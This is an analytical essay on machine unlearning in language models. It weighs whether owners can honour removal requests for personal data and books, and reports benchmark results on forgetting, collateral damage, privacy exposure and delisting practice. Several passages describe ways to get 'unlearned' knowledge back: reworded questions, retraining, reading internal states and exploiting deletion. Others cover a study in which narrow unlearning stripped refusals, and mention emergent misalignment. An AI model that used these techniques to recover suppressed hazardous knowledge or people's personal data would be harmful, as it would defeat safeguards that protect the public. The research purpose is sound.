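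The EDPB's approach fits the measurements much better than Hamburg's, because it depends on what people can extract from a particular model. Germany's federal data protection commissioner has since taken a similar view of the facts, stating that language models can reproduce personal information word for word (BfDI, 2025). But the EDPB's opinion sets no threshold for an insignificant probability. Even if a chatbot gave out Susan's number only once in 1,000 attempts, a stalker could ask 1,000 times. The test also applies to the model as a whole, so a model is not anonymous if anyone's address can be extracted from it, even if it contains nothing about Susan.

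### Testing a particular request

A model's owner who receives a request can measure how much of a particular text the model has memorized, because it has the parameters and can calculate the probabilities directly. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities in a commercial model. If J. K. Rowling asked Meta whether Llama 3.1 70B contains her first novel, the truthful answer would be yes. For Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, the tests found almost nothing beyond a few short passages.

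Kadrey could still object that Meta trained on his novel without permission, but not that Meta is distributing it inside the model.

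## Whether a request can be turned into a removal that works

Suppose J. K. Rowling asks Meta to remove her first novel from Llama 3.1 70B, which has memorized nearly all of it. Meta might reply that nobody knows how to take a single book out of a trained model, and that it can't have a duty to do the impossible. Meta would be relying on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Floridi applies to removal, as do Aslam and colleagues.

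The principle excuses less than it seems to. Meta could retrain Llama without the novel, so its real objection is the expense, which someone has to weigh against the author's claim. Aslam and colleagues also point out that more forgetting is possible for machines than for people. Nobody can reasonably demand that a friend completely forget an embarrassing evening, because human memory doesn't allow it. But a model's owner can retrain it from scratch without the data, so the same demand may be reasonable.

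Even being truly unable to meet a duty doesn't always cancel it. Someone who borrows a book and loses it can't return it, but still owes the lender a replacement. Model owners are often in a similar position, because they chose to train on material without preparing to remove any of it. Aslam and colleagues compare unlearning research to building fire extinguishers with little attention to preventing fires. They want owners to record where their data came from, tag material they may have to delete, and build models in parts that are easier to retrain.

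Saving copies of a model during training can make later removal easier. A University of Maryland team used such copies to remove fictional biographies and copyrighted books from models, according to *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, an article from the AI institute TRAILS. Even copies from very early in training were useful. An owner who kept no copies can't use this method now, but could have kept them. In such cases, the owner's duty is to prepare before training begins. But Floridi worries that if removal becomes easy, owners may train on everything and plan to unlearn it later.

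Floridi also notes that when a company can't do something in the required way, it may have to stop doing it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country until it had made minor changes. Withdrawing a whole service over one phone number would be disproportionate. In most cases the owner must still do the next best thing, such as adding a filter now and leaving the material out of the next model. How much that achieves depends on whether the owner can find the right data and tell whether a removal has worked.

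### Finding the passages behind a song

An owner such as Rowling would name a book, but an unlearning method needs a forget set of particular passages. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested how well an owner can get from a named work to a forget set. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The aim is to stop a model from reciting a work while keeping its knowledge about the work. For example, a model that can no longer recite the first *Harry Potter* novel should still know that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs.

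The words of a popular song appear in many places besides lyrics websites. In one collection of training text, researchers found parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. Its words also appear in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob, and a food review that uses the chorus to describe a sandwich. Some of the lyrics may be older than the song. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of its lyrics matched training text collected before the song came out.

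For each of six models, the researchers chose 50 works that the model could partly recite and built forget sets in four ways. Two methods ranked documents by the words they shared with the work, and a third searched for exact matches. The fourth used the passages on which the researchers would later test the model. They treat the fourth method as a stress test, though an owner with a copy of the book could do something similar. A passage counted as suppressed if the model's probability of continuing it exactly fell below 0.1 percent, the threshold that Cooper's team used for memorized books.

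With an unlearning method called SimNPO, each of the three searches suppressed on average only about a fifth of the requested passages, along with about a quarter of the passages from works that nobody had asked to remove. Using the test passages directly suppressed 99 percent of the requested text, but it also suppressed 86 percent of the rest and lowered the models' scores on a reasoning test by an average of 16 points.

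The researchers then tested two other methods on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, and RMU, which the WMDP team introduced, scrambles the model's internal processing. The table gives averages for three of the smaller models, with the change in ability averaged over six general tests.

| Forget set | Unlearning method | Requested passages suppressed | Other works' passages suppressed | Change in ability (points) |
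|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Word search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Word search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that none of these combinations is selective. That may matter little for some requests. UNDIAL barely reduced general ability, and the models' accuracy on questions about the songs and books fell by less than three points. If the other works are also copyrighted songs, a copyright owner might be glad that the model has stopped reproducing them too. It would matter more for books in the public domain, which users are free to copy, or for lyrics that the model's owner has paid to use. But the test measures only whether a model continues a passage exactly,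 so even the best result in the table is evidence of suppression, not removal.

### Testing whether the model has lost it

In 2023 a Microsoft paper, *Who's Harry Potter?*, reported that about one hour of further training on a single processor had "effectively" erased a small Llama model's ability to recall *Harry Potter*. The model's original training had taken 184,000 processor-hours. But Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) warns that information can look forgotten in standard tests even when people can still recover it.

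Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six removal methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). They used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. They trained a small Llama model on all the authors, then tried to remove two, ten or twenty of them. Two of the methods changed only the prompt, and their scores fell sharply as the number of authors to be removed grew. The other four changed the model's parameters.

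The standard score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a model's behavior on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model that never saw them. With two authors to forget, the four methods that changed parameters scored between 0.765 and 0.999. The researchers then had a second model reword the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles and try again when an attempt failed. The models that had gone through unlearning leaked information in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of cases, compared with 87.5 percent for one that had not.

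These leak rates may be too high. Another model labeled the leaks, and three of the ten labels a researcher checked by hand were wrong. In one case, it labeled an answer a leak even though the answer gave an author's father as an architect and he was a florist. Some facts are also easy to guess. For instance, a model might correctly output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City without having been trained on his biography. The 87.5 percent comes from a model that had been trained on it, so it doesn't show how often a guess succeeds. But a model also recovered that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, which would be hard to guess. The study is good evidence that real leaks can occur despite a near-perfect score, but weaker evidence of how many there are.

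Just translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only about 3 percent of cases, by a different measure. Other models may behave differently, since *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting in one language carries over to others very unevenly.

One version of the method in *Divergence Decoding* (2026) leaked less on the same benchmark. Under repeated questioning, it revealed no more than a model retrained without the documents about the fictional authors. A retrained model is the right comparison because it too will sometimes guess correctly. Still, fictional authors are an easy case, since the researchers know exactly which documents mention them.

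Other common tests can overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report on a study by Anthropic, describes 23 models that had undergone unlearning of knowledge about computer attacks. Some scored close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test, but 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also reports that text could still be recovered from models' internal states after their outputs appeared free of it.

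The opposite mistake is to give a broken model credit for forgetting. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, describes a model that, after unlearning, just repeated the same word whether researchers asked which city someone lived in or what color a person's hair was in a photograph. It would have scored well on a test that counted only leaks.

Further training can also bring knowledge back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, restored most of what several methods had seemed to remove. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some such tests add so much new information that they may reteach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger guarded against this by scoring only facts that the extra training had left out. The risk of knowledge returning is greatest for open-weight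 models, but owners of closed models also update them and should repeat their tests after each update.

### Well-known and obscure facts

Well-known facts are harder to remove than obscure ones. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,600 questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They then used four methods to try to remove either the most or the least popular tenth from several models. They scored each model by how much of the correct answer appeared in its reply.

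In Gemma 7B, the score for popular facts started at 0.91, and three of the methods left it at 0.85 or higher. The fourth lowered it to 0.74, but also cut the score on facts the model was supposed to keep from 0.50 to 0.32. The score for rare facts started at 0.46 and fell further, to between 0.25 and 0.32, but the score on facts to keep also fell, to between 0.38 and 0.47. The simplest method did remove popular facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the model then scored only 41 percent on facts it should have kept, compared with 87 percent after the same method removed rare ones. In one example, a Llama model said that the capital of France was "LaBaguette".

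This suggests that Susan's phone number, which may appear on a single page, would be easier to remove than Rowling's sentences, which are all over the internet. However, the researchers first gave every model extra training on all the questions, so even the rare facts had been taught recently. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, reports that models respond differently to unlearning depending on whether they learned a fact in their main training or later. A model would have learned Susan's number in its main training, so the result may not apply to her. The same doubt applies to experiments with fictional authors.

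### What an owner can promise

A removal request is most feasible when it concerns a few documents that the model's owner can find by searching for a distinctive name or number. If Susan asks for her number to be removed, the owner can tell her that it has searched its training data for the number in the usual formats and deleted the pages it found, and that it will train its next model without them. It can add that a filter will block the number until then. It can't truthfully tell her that the number is gone from the current model, or that no later model will produce it.

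If the owner uses approximate unlearning in the meantime, it should promise only what it has tested. For example, it could say that the model did not reveal the number in several thousand varied attempts, in the languages its users speak, and that a model trained without her page did no better. Owners rarely have that second model, but they could train a small one to check how well their method works.

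Removing a song or a novel is harder. A model's owner can promise that the model will very rarely recite the work, and can back this up with a filter. It can also exclude the copies it finds from the next training run. This may remove nearly everything about an obscure novel, but if the novel is famous, the owner should admit that quotations, reviews and fan sites will remain unless it deletes those too.

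A specialized body of knowledge, such as the biology in the papers that O'Brien's team filtered out, can feasibly be kept out of a model before training, at least if the model is small. An owner who acts after training should say only that it has made the knowledge harder to get. No current method can reliably remove a broad subject, an artist's style or a general ability from a trained model and leave everything else intact, so an owner who receives such a request should offer to limit the model's outputs and describe this as a limit, not a removal. The owner should do the same for a man like Holmen, because the false accusation against him may not have come from any document.

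Meta could leave Rowling's novel out of its next model, but it can't promise her anything about the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded.

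## What else is lost when one subject is removed

Critics of removal worry that taking one category of knowledge out of a model will erode others. One reason is that an owner who grants one request may find the next harder to refuse. The other is technical, since even a single removal may make the model worse for people who use it for something else.

### Dependence and imprecise methods

A model can lose other abilities that depend on the removed subject. If an owner deletes everything about how viruses spread from the training data and retrains from scratch, the new model will be worse at explaining vaccines, however careful the owner was. An imprecise unlearning method can also damage unrelated abilities. Since facts share parameters, making one passage less likely may also change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

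Comparing an altered model with a retrained one helps to separate these causes. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave a language model extra training on BBC news articles, tried eight methods of removing some of them, and scored its answers to questions about the rest. The original model scored 55.2 out of 100, and a model trained without the unwanted articles scored 55.0. Seven of the eight methods produced scores between 0 and 45.4. The eighth scored 55.8, but it had removed almost nothing. In this test, nearly all the damage came from the removal methods rather than from the loss of the articles.

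News articles are easy to separate, because a report about a party's new treasurer doesn't help anyone answer questions about a bombing. Other subjects overlap. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark called BLUR, give the example of a user who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which doctors use as a medicine but someone could also use as a weapon. It is unclear whether the question belongs with what the model should forget or what it should keep.

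An owner who adds more harmless biology to the retain set to protect ordinary virology may also bring back some dangerous virology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that a retain set too close to the target can teach the model the target again. The WMDP team collected harmless biology texts but found that its method worked better with general Wikipedia articles.

### Losses in nearby subjects

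The WMDP team removed hazardous biology and knowledge of computer attacks from Zephyr-7B together. All the tests below offer four possible answers. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4, which gives k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

The table gives the scores from the paper's first version, which differ slightly from those in later versions, and the shares of known answers calculated from them.

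| Test | Score before | Score after | Known before | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (target) | 65.5% | 29.3% | 54% | 6% |
| Computer attacks (target) | 42.9% | 24.9% | 24% | 0% |
| Ordinary virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 37% | 0% |
| Ordinary computer security | 63% | 50% | 51% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% | 45% | 43% |

The removal did the most damage in the subjects closest to the targets. The model lost all the introductory virology it had known and about a third of what it knew about computer security, while its scores in college biology and college computer science held up.

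Whether the removal was worthwhile depends on what people ask. Suppose, as an invented example, that of every 100,000 questions, 10 are about hazardous biology, 10 about computer attacks, 200 about ordinary virology, 200 about ordinary computer security, and the rest about everything else. Given the shares in the table, removal takes away about 7 hazardous answers, along with about 73 answers on virology, 35 on computer security and 2,000 on other subjects. That is roughly 300 harmless answers lost for each hazardous one.

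Most of the harmless knowledge lost comes from the two-point fall in general knowledge, which is small but affects nearly every user. A model's owner might accept losing 300 other answers to block one about weapons, but probably not to block one line of a song. A virology department would consider the same model useless.

Multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested a version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had released after unlearning. They took keywords from the hazardous papers, had a language model write harmless questions based on them, and discarded any question that the papers themselves could answer. Another model graded the answers to the remaining 105 questions from 1 to 10. None of the original model's answers got the lowest grade, which usually means an answer is incomplete or gibberish.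 After unlearning, 45.7 percent did, although the general knowledge score had barely fallen. The altered model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7 percent, but they trained a program to find questions the model would fail and kept only those with the worst answers. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would fail on ordinary users' questions.

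The gaps were hard to repair. In a second experiment, the team removed harmful text about subjects such as drugs and weapons from another model, then trained it on the harmless questions it now failed. Its answers improved, but harmful answers returned in 10 percent of cases with one form of training and 90 percent with another. The team also added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, but the share of nearby questions with the lowest grade fluctuated, going from 38.5 percent to 8.1 percent, then 65.2 percent, then 27.6 percent. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar gaps in models that handle pictures and text.

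A model can answer a harmless question worse when it appears next to a forbidden one. After removing knowledge of Harry Potter from a model, Hu and colleagues asked it two questions at once, such as what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called. Byrnison is a character in another author's novels. When they asked only the unrelated question, the answers overlapped with the original model's by 0.26 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the unlearning method. When they asked both, the overlap fell to between 0.10 and 0.15. Some of this drop may come simply from asking two questions at once, which the main results can't rule out because they don't show how the original model scored on the pairs.

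Another of their tests avoids that problem. They took general knowledge questions and replaced one wrong answer with a term from the removed subject. One algebra question offered "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme, as a possible answer. Accuracy fell from 61 to 50 percent for a model altered with RMU, the WMDP team's method, but hardly changed for models altered with the other methods. RMU seems to have made the model less accurate when certain words appear, whatever the question is about.

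### Removing refusals

Owners sometimes want to remove a behavior, such as refusals in a medical chatbot that has to answer questions a general chatbot might decline. Behaviors overlap too. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used unlearning to make two small models stop refusing one category of request, then measured refusals in six others. The table shows how often Mistral-7B refused when the target was a broad category called "safety". The last column shows the results when the researchers also trained the model to keep refusing requests in the other categories.

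| Category | Original model | Safety refusals removed | Removed, with other refusals in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Computer security | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

The general knowledge score fell by only about one point, so an owner who checked only that score would have missed the change. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from refusing every request in the bias test to refusing 62 percent. The added examples restored all of Mistral's lost refusals about computer security but less than a third of those it had lost on bias.

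Emergent misalignment is bad behavior that spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious responses to ordinary prompts. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusals, and showed that a model can lose safeguards its owner meant to keep. This is less alarming than a model that gives unsolicited malicious advice. Ordinary further training caused similar losses, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning.

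A narrower target did less damage. When the team removed refusals about computer security, Mistral's safety refusals fell from 94 to 64 percent and Qwen's from 98 to 91, while refusals on bias fell by no more than six points. The researchers had also compared how Mistral processes each category internally, and found that safety overlapped with all the others, while computer security overlapped mainly with safety. These overlaps match where the refusals disappeared. An owner could check for such overlap before agreeing to a removal, though two targets are too few to show how well the check predicts damage.

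### Exposure of the people who remain

Removing one person's data can also make other people's data easier to detect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A correct guess can be harmful. If a model was trained only on records of patients with one disease, knowing that Susan's record was included reveals her diagnosis.

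The team trained models on 50,000 small pictures and ranked the pictures by how easily an attack could detect that they had been used in training. When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures that had not been used, the attack detected 1.5 percent of the training pictures. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed pictures out of the calculation reduced this to 0.1 percent. But when the team deleted those pictures and retrained, the attack still detected 0.6 percent of the others. Deleting 5,000 random pictures instead made almost no difference to the detection rate.

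An unusual picture probably stands out less when the data contains similar, even stranger pictures. Deleting just ten well-chosen pictures raised an attack's accuracy on one remaining picture from 66 to 81 percent. Someone could therefore request deletions to expose another person.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that lets people test a model and request deletions before it releases the weights. Bob finds that the model doesn't reveal his information, so he reasonably requests nothing. The company then processes everyone else's requests and releases a model that does reveal his information, when it is too late for him to object.

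The effect isn't inevitable. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defense that filters out exposed records and trains with a formal privacy method that adds random noise. On pictures of handwritten digits, the most exposed remaining picture was much safer than a planted test picture had been before filtering. Both studies used small image models, so their figures may not apply to a chatbot.

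Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that even perfect retraining can expose other people. In their simplest example, five colleagues earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and their employer publishes the median, $50,000. Alice, who earns $70,000, then has her record deleted. If the employer takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is $40,000, so deleting Alice's record reveals a colleague's salary.

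An attacker who controls several records can learn much more. Imagine a service that reports the approximate number of names whose record count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker adds three records under Susan's name and later deletes two. If Susan's own record is in the data, her count falls from four to two, and the service now includes her name in the total. Otherwise, her count falls from three to one, and the service leaves her name out. Because the reported totals are approximate, doing this once reveals little, but an attacker who repeats it for many groups of names can reconstruct nearly the whole list of names.

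Cohen and colleagues prove that for one specially designed task, an attacker needs to control only a few records, even though the owner could perform the task privately if nobody deleted anything. Chatbots don't perform tasks like this, and the attacker has to see a new result after each deletion. An owner that handles deletion requests once a year gives an attacker far fewer results to compare.

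### Who leaves the data

People who ask for deletion are unlikely to be a random sample. If most of the customers who ask a bank to delete their data are older, the bank's model may become less accurate for the older customers whose data remains.

Evidence that deleting data makes a model less fair is weak so far. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested deletion on three datasets, covering people's incomes, bank customers and criminal reoffending. Deleting up to 20 percent of records at random had no clear effect on fairness between groups. Deleting half the records of one group, such as women, and retraining changed fairness only slightly. Training separate models on separate portions of the data was usually fairer than full retraining if the people most likely to request deletion were placed in the same portions. For image models, *The Impact of Generalization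 Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness in Image Classification* (2024) found that deleting several layers of unusual pictures may increase bias, probably because it lowers accuracy for underrepresented groups.

Coordinated requests can do more damage than separate ones. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a romance writers' guild whose members vote to withdraw all their novels. They also analyze a simple model that must learn two equally common kinds of case and forgets a kind only when its last example is gone. The requesters can delete about half the data, so each kind has an even chance of being small enough for them to delete completely, but they can't delete both.

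A coordinated group can see which kind is smaller and succeeds unless both are too large, so its chance of success is three in four. People who act separately have to guess which kind to delete, and they succeed half the time. After a success, the model guesses on half of all cases and gets half of those wrong, so its error rate is one quarter. The expected error is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 with coordination and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 without it, so coordination raises the expected error by half. This assumes that the requesters want to do as much damage as possible, which the novelists presumably don't. But if every romance writer left, the model would get worse at romance whatever their motives, even with perfect retraining.

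### Many removals in a row

Most experiments remove one set of data once, but a company may receive removal requests every week. Lee and colleagues point out that European law gives companies about a month to respond, so a company may have to alter a model it has already altered for someone else.

Researchers divided 3.3 million tokens of news into four equal parts and removed them from a model one after another. The model's score on the articles it was supposed to keep tended to fall substantially as removals accumulated, and it also fell as the researchers removed more text at once. Saving up requests for one large round of approximate unlearning is therefore unlikely to prevent the damage. Saving up requests and then retraining should prevent most of it, because each new model starts without the side effects of earlier removals. The methods date from 2024 and the test stops at four removals,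 so it doesn't show how well a current method would work over hundreds of removals.

### Whether filtering does less damage

Of the targets in these experiments, hazardous biology and broad refusals are the most entangled with things an owner wants to keep. Computer security is also badly entangled, since people who defend a network need to know how others attack it. Chemistry may be just as entangled. The WMDP team wrote questions about it but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. A phone number is at the other extreme, because almost no other answer depends on it. An imprecise method can still damage more than its target, as when attempts to remove one song also suppressed others.

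Filtering data before training avoids the damage that imprecise unlearning methods cause. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained lost no unrelated abilities, but that result doesn't cover related ones such as ordinary virology. The team chose to delete too much rather than too little, so the filter probably removed harmless biology too. An overcautious filter made Stable Diffusion 2.0 obviously worse at generating pictures of people.

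More precise filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that work on individual tokens instead of whole documents. It describes dual-use information as hard to filter well, but filtering as safer than current safeguards added after training. It also reports that a developer could later train the missing material back in at reasonable cost, for instance if a filter removed too much.

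Developers can also confine dual-use knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this can produce two models, so a developer could give trusted virologists the complete one and everyone else the other. The developer has to plan for this before training. For a model that already exists, filtering its outputs will probably harm ordinary users less than trying to unlearn a subject as entangled as virology.

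## Whether honoring one kind of request invites others

Removing a person's phone number from a model might damage nothing else in it and still be a mistake, if it made it harder for the model's owner to refuse a minister who wants a bribery conviction removed. People who make this slippery-slope argument can agree that removing the number is harmless in itself, because they object to what it leads to.

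The argument justifies refusing Susan only if granting her request would make political removals more likely and refusing her is the best way to prevent them. The second condition is hard to meet, because an owner can usually grant her request and refuse the minister's.

Political removals could become more likely in several ways. An owner that builds a system for removing facts about Susan can also use it on facts about the minister, and the minister can cite her case as a precedent. A vague rule, such as removing whatever is "no longer relevant" (a phrase from *Google Spain*), may cover an old conviction as well as an old phone number. And if requests are free and easy to make, people with something to hide can keep asking until a tired reviewer agrees.

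The worry about shared tools is probably the weakest. Owners can already suppress a political subject with filters or further training, and a government that can order removals doesn't need a privacy request as a precedent, as China's rules for training data show. A precedent should carry over only if the reason for the first decision also applies to the second. Susan is a private person whose number strangers don't need, and neither reason supports the minister's request. Vague rules and requests that are too easy to make are more dangerous. An owner can limit these risks with narrower criteria, proof of identity, and reviewers who have time to read the evidence.

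### Misuse, overuse and underuse

Slippery-slope arguments about unlearning concern its misuse, which Floridi expects if approximate unlearning ever works well. Autocrats could use it for censorship and propaganda, and criminals could use it for new forms of ransomware. Floridi thinks less extreme cases will be harder to judge, such as leaving out an unflattering fact for public relations.

Overuse of unlearning would come from well-meaning owners who train on everything because they expect to unlearn data later. Floridi thinks something similar has already happened online, where companies collect information first and block it later if they have to. In that case, the ability to honor requests would lead to more careless training, which hurts people who never find out that a model contains their data. Owners who can meet a request only by retraining are less tempted to train this way, because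 retraining is expensive.

Removal can also be underused, because filters cost so little that owners may never remove anything unless the law makes them. Underuse is harder to study than overuse. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which lists studies of excessive removal by internet companies, hopes for more data from people whose valid requests those companies ignored. Researchers therefore know more about wrongful removals than about wrongful refusals, which can make honoring one request seem more likely to invite others than it is.

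### Google's delisting decisions

Search engines have handled removal requests for much longer than model owners have. By February 2025, Google had received about 1.7 million requests to delist 6.8 million links under European privacy law and had delisted 51.3 percent of the links it had finished reviewing, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*.

If privacy requests led easily to political ones, Google should have started granting both. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google staff, broke down Google's decisions from January 2016 to May 2019 by page content.

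| Content of the page | Links delisted |
|---|---|
| Address, contact details or personal pictures | 96.8% |
| Health, sexuality, religion or similar | 92.6% |
| Crime | 48.2% |
| Wrongdoing at work | 19.5% |
| Political activity | 3.4% |

Google also delisted 77.2 percent of the links in requests from minors, but only 13.2 percent of those in requests from politicians and officials. It never delisted a link for a company.

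The categories stayed clearly separate, though the figure for political pages may look better than it should. The reviewers who decided each request also labeled the page, so a reviewer who sympathized with a councillor might have labeled a story "personal" instead of "political". Outsiders can't check the labels because Google keeps the links secret. The figure for politicians is harder to distort this way because it depends on who made the request.

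The boundary was weakest around crime, where Google delisted nearly half the links. This suggests that historians have more reason to worry about court reports than about political news. Some of the delisted links concerned acquittals or old convictions, though, so the figure doesn't show that half the decisions were wrong.

Professional requesters also did better than ordinary people. The thousand most active requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management companies, submitted 16.3 percent of the links and obtained 23.4 percent of the delistings. This works out to a success rate of about 64 percent, compared with 41 percent for everyone else. They may have chosen better cases or known how to present weak ones.

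The overall share of requests that Google grants has risen. It was 41 percent after the first year, according to ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links* (2015), 43.4 percent in early 2018, according to Fortune (2018), and 44.5 percent in May 2019, according to Bertram and colleagues. The totals for May 2019 and 2025 suggest that Google has granted about 60 percent in between, if it counted the same way throughout. Standards may have slipped, or people may have learned what to ask for, since about a quarter of requests after 2016 failed because of mistakes such as incomplete web addresses. It isn't possible to tell from the totals which explanation is right, or whether the political share has changed.

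Polskie Radio reports that companies, public institutions and politicians in Poland increasingly use the procedure. This is also weak evidence of a slippery slope, because the slope depends on whether their requests succeed.

Delisting spread to less liberal governments. Russia passed a law in 2015 that lets citizens have links to false or "obsolete" information removed, and Turkey recognized its own version in 2016. European privacy law may have given these governments a respectable model. But both had other ways to restrict the press, so refusing requests from people like Mario Costeja González would probably have protected few Russian or Turkish readers.

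A person at Google reviews every privacy request, which sometimes catches fraud. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent documents as evidence that a court had acquitted him, and Google delisted 150 links. He later asked it to delist reports that he had been convicted of forging court documents. The reviewers then found that the acquittal documents were forged and restored all the links. A model's owner could not have corrected the mistake so easily after retraining the model without those reports.

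### Copyright complaints and true reporting

Copyright complaints show what can happen when review is less careful. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, a company avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. The company may have to pay damages if it refuses a valid complaint, but it usually loses nothing by granting an invalid one.

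In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from 108 million copyright complaints, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. One in 25 targeted a page that didn't match the work it had supposedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million misdirected complaints in six months. Google was then acting on 97.5 percent of complaints, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

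Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample came from a single archive, Lumen, and that most of the complaints went to Google. The 30 percent figure therefore may not hold for other companies. "Questionable" also covers complaints that may have been valid but didn't clearly identify the material, so the mismatched pages are better evidence of error.

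Urban and colleagues describe how this system spread beyond copyright. Twitter, Facebook and Yahoo adapted it for trademark complaints, and other companies used similar procedures for delisting. But the standard for granting a request still varied. Google grants nearly all copyright complaints but only about half of privacy requests, because the law rewards quick removal in copyright cases and requires it to weigh the public interest in privacy cases.

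The worst abuses came from people who disguised one kind of request as another. Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation management firm, sent thousands of false copyright complaints between 2015 and 2021, according to a *Washington Post* investigation recounted by Techdirt. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* found that half of 78 articles the firm had targeted concerned business or financial corruption. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a similar campaign in 2024 against articles about a Russian Olympian.

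One way to suppress an article is to copy it, post the copy with an earlier date, and accuse the original of infringement. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that people did this to the British site Byline Times over its coverage of Russia. Freelancers sell takedown requests for as little as €20. If only one in a hundred worked, each success would cost about €2,000, a small sum for a company hiding a fraud. Waugh also cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million copyright complaints a day. If they read every complaint, each reviewer would have about three seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. By contrast, Google received 3,000 to 4,000 privacy requests a week in early 2025.

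Google replies that most copyright removals come from people with a record of valid complaints. That is probably true, but Google receives so many complaints that even if only a small share are invalid, they could hide a lot of journalism.

These cases support a narrower worry than the usual slippery slope. Google accepted false claims about who had copied whom, but it did not gradually come to think that it should protect corrupt officials as well as songs. Refusing honest authors would be a poor remedy, because a model's owner can ask for evidence of authorship and penalize people who lie.

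The danger may be greater for models than for search engines. Search professionals noticed when an article by the trade magazine Press Gazette disappeared from Google in June 2026, and Google restored it within days. If an owner dropped the same article from the model's training data, the magazine would probably never find out.

Some governments don't disguise their removal requests. Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* mentions a notice showing that the Indian government sought the removal of references to a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A model owner that refused every privacy and copyright request would still receive orders like this one.

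### Requesters who coordinate or react

Honoring one request can also invite more of the same kind. If a model's owner removes one novelist's books, her colleagues may ask too, and they may coordinate their requests. Cianfarani and Cohen studied how much this could affect a model.

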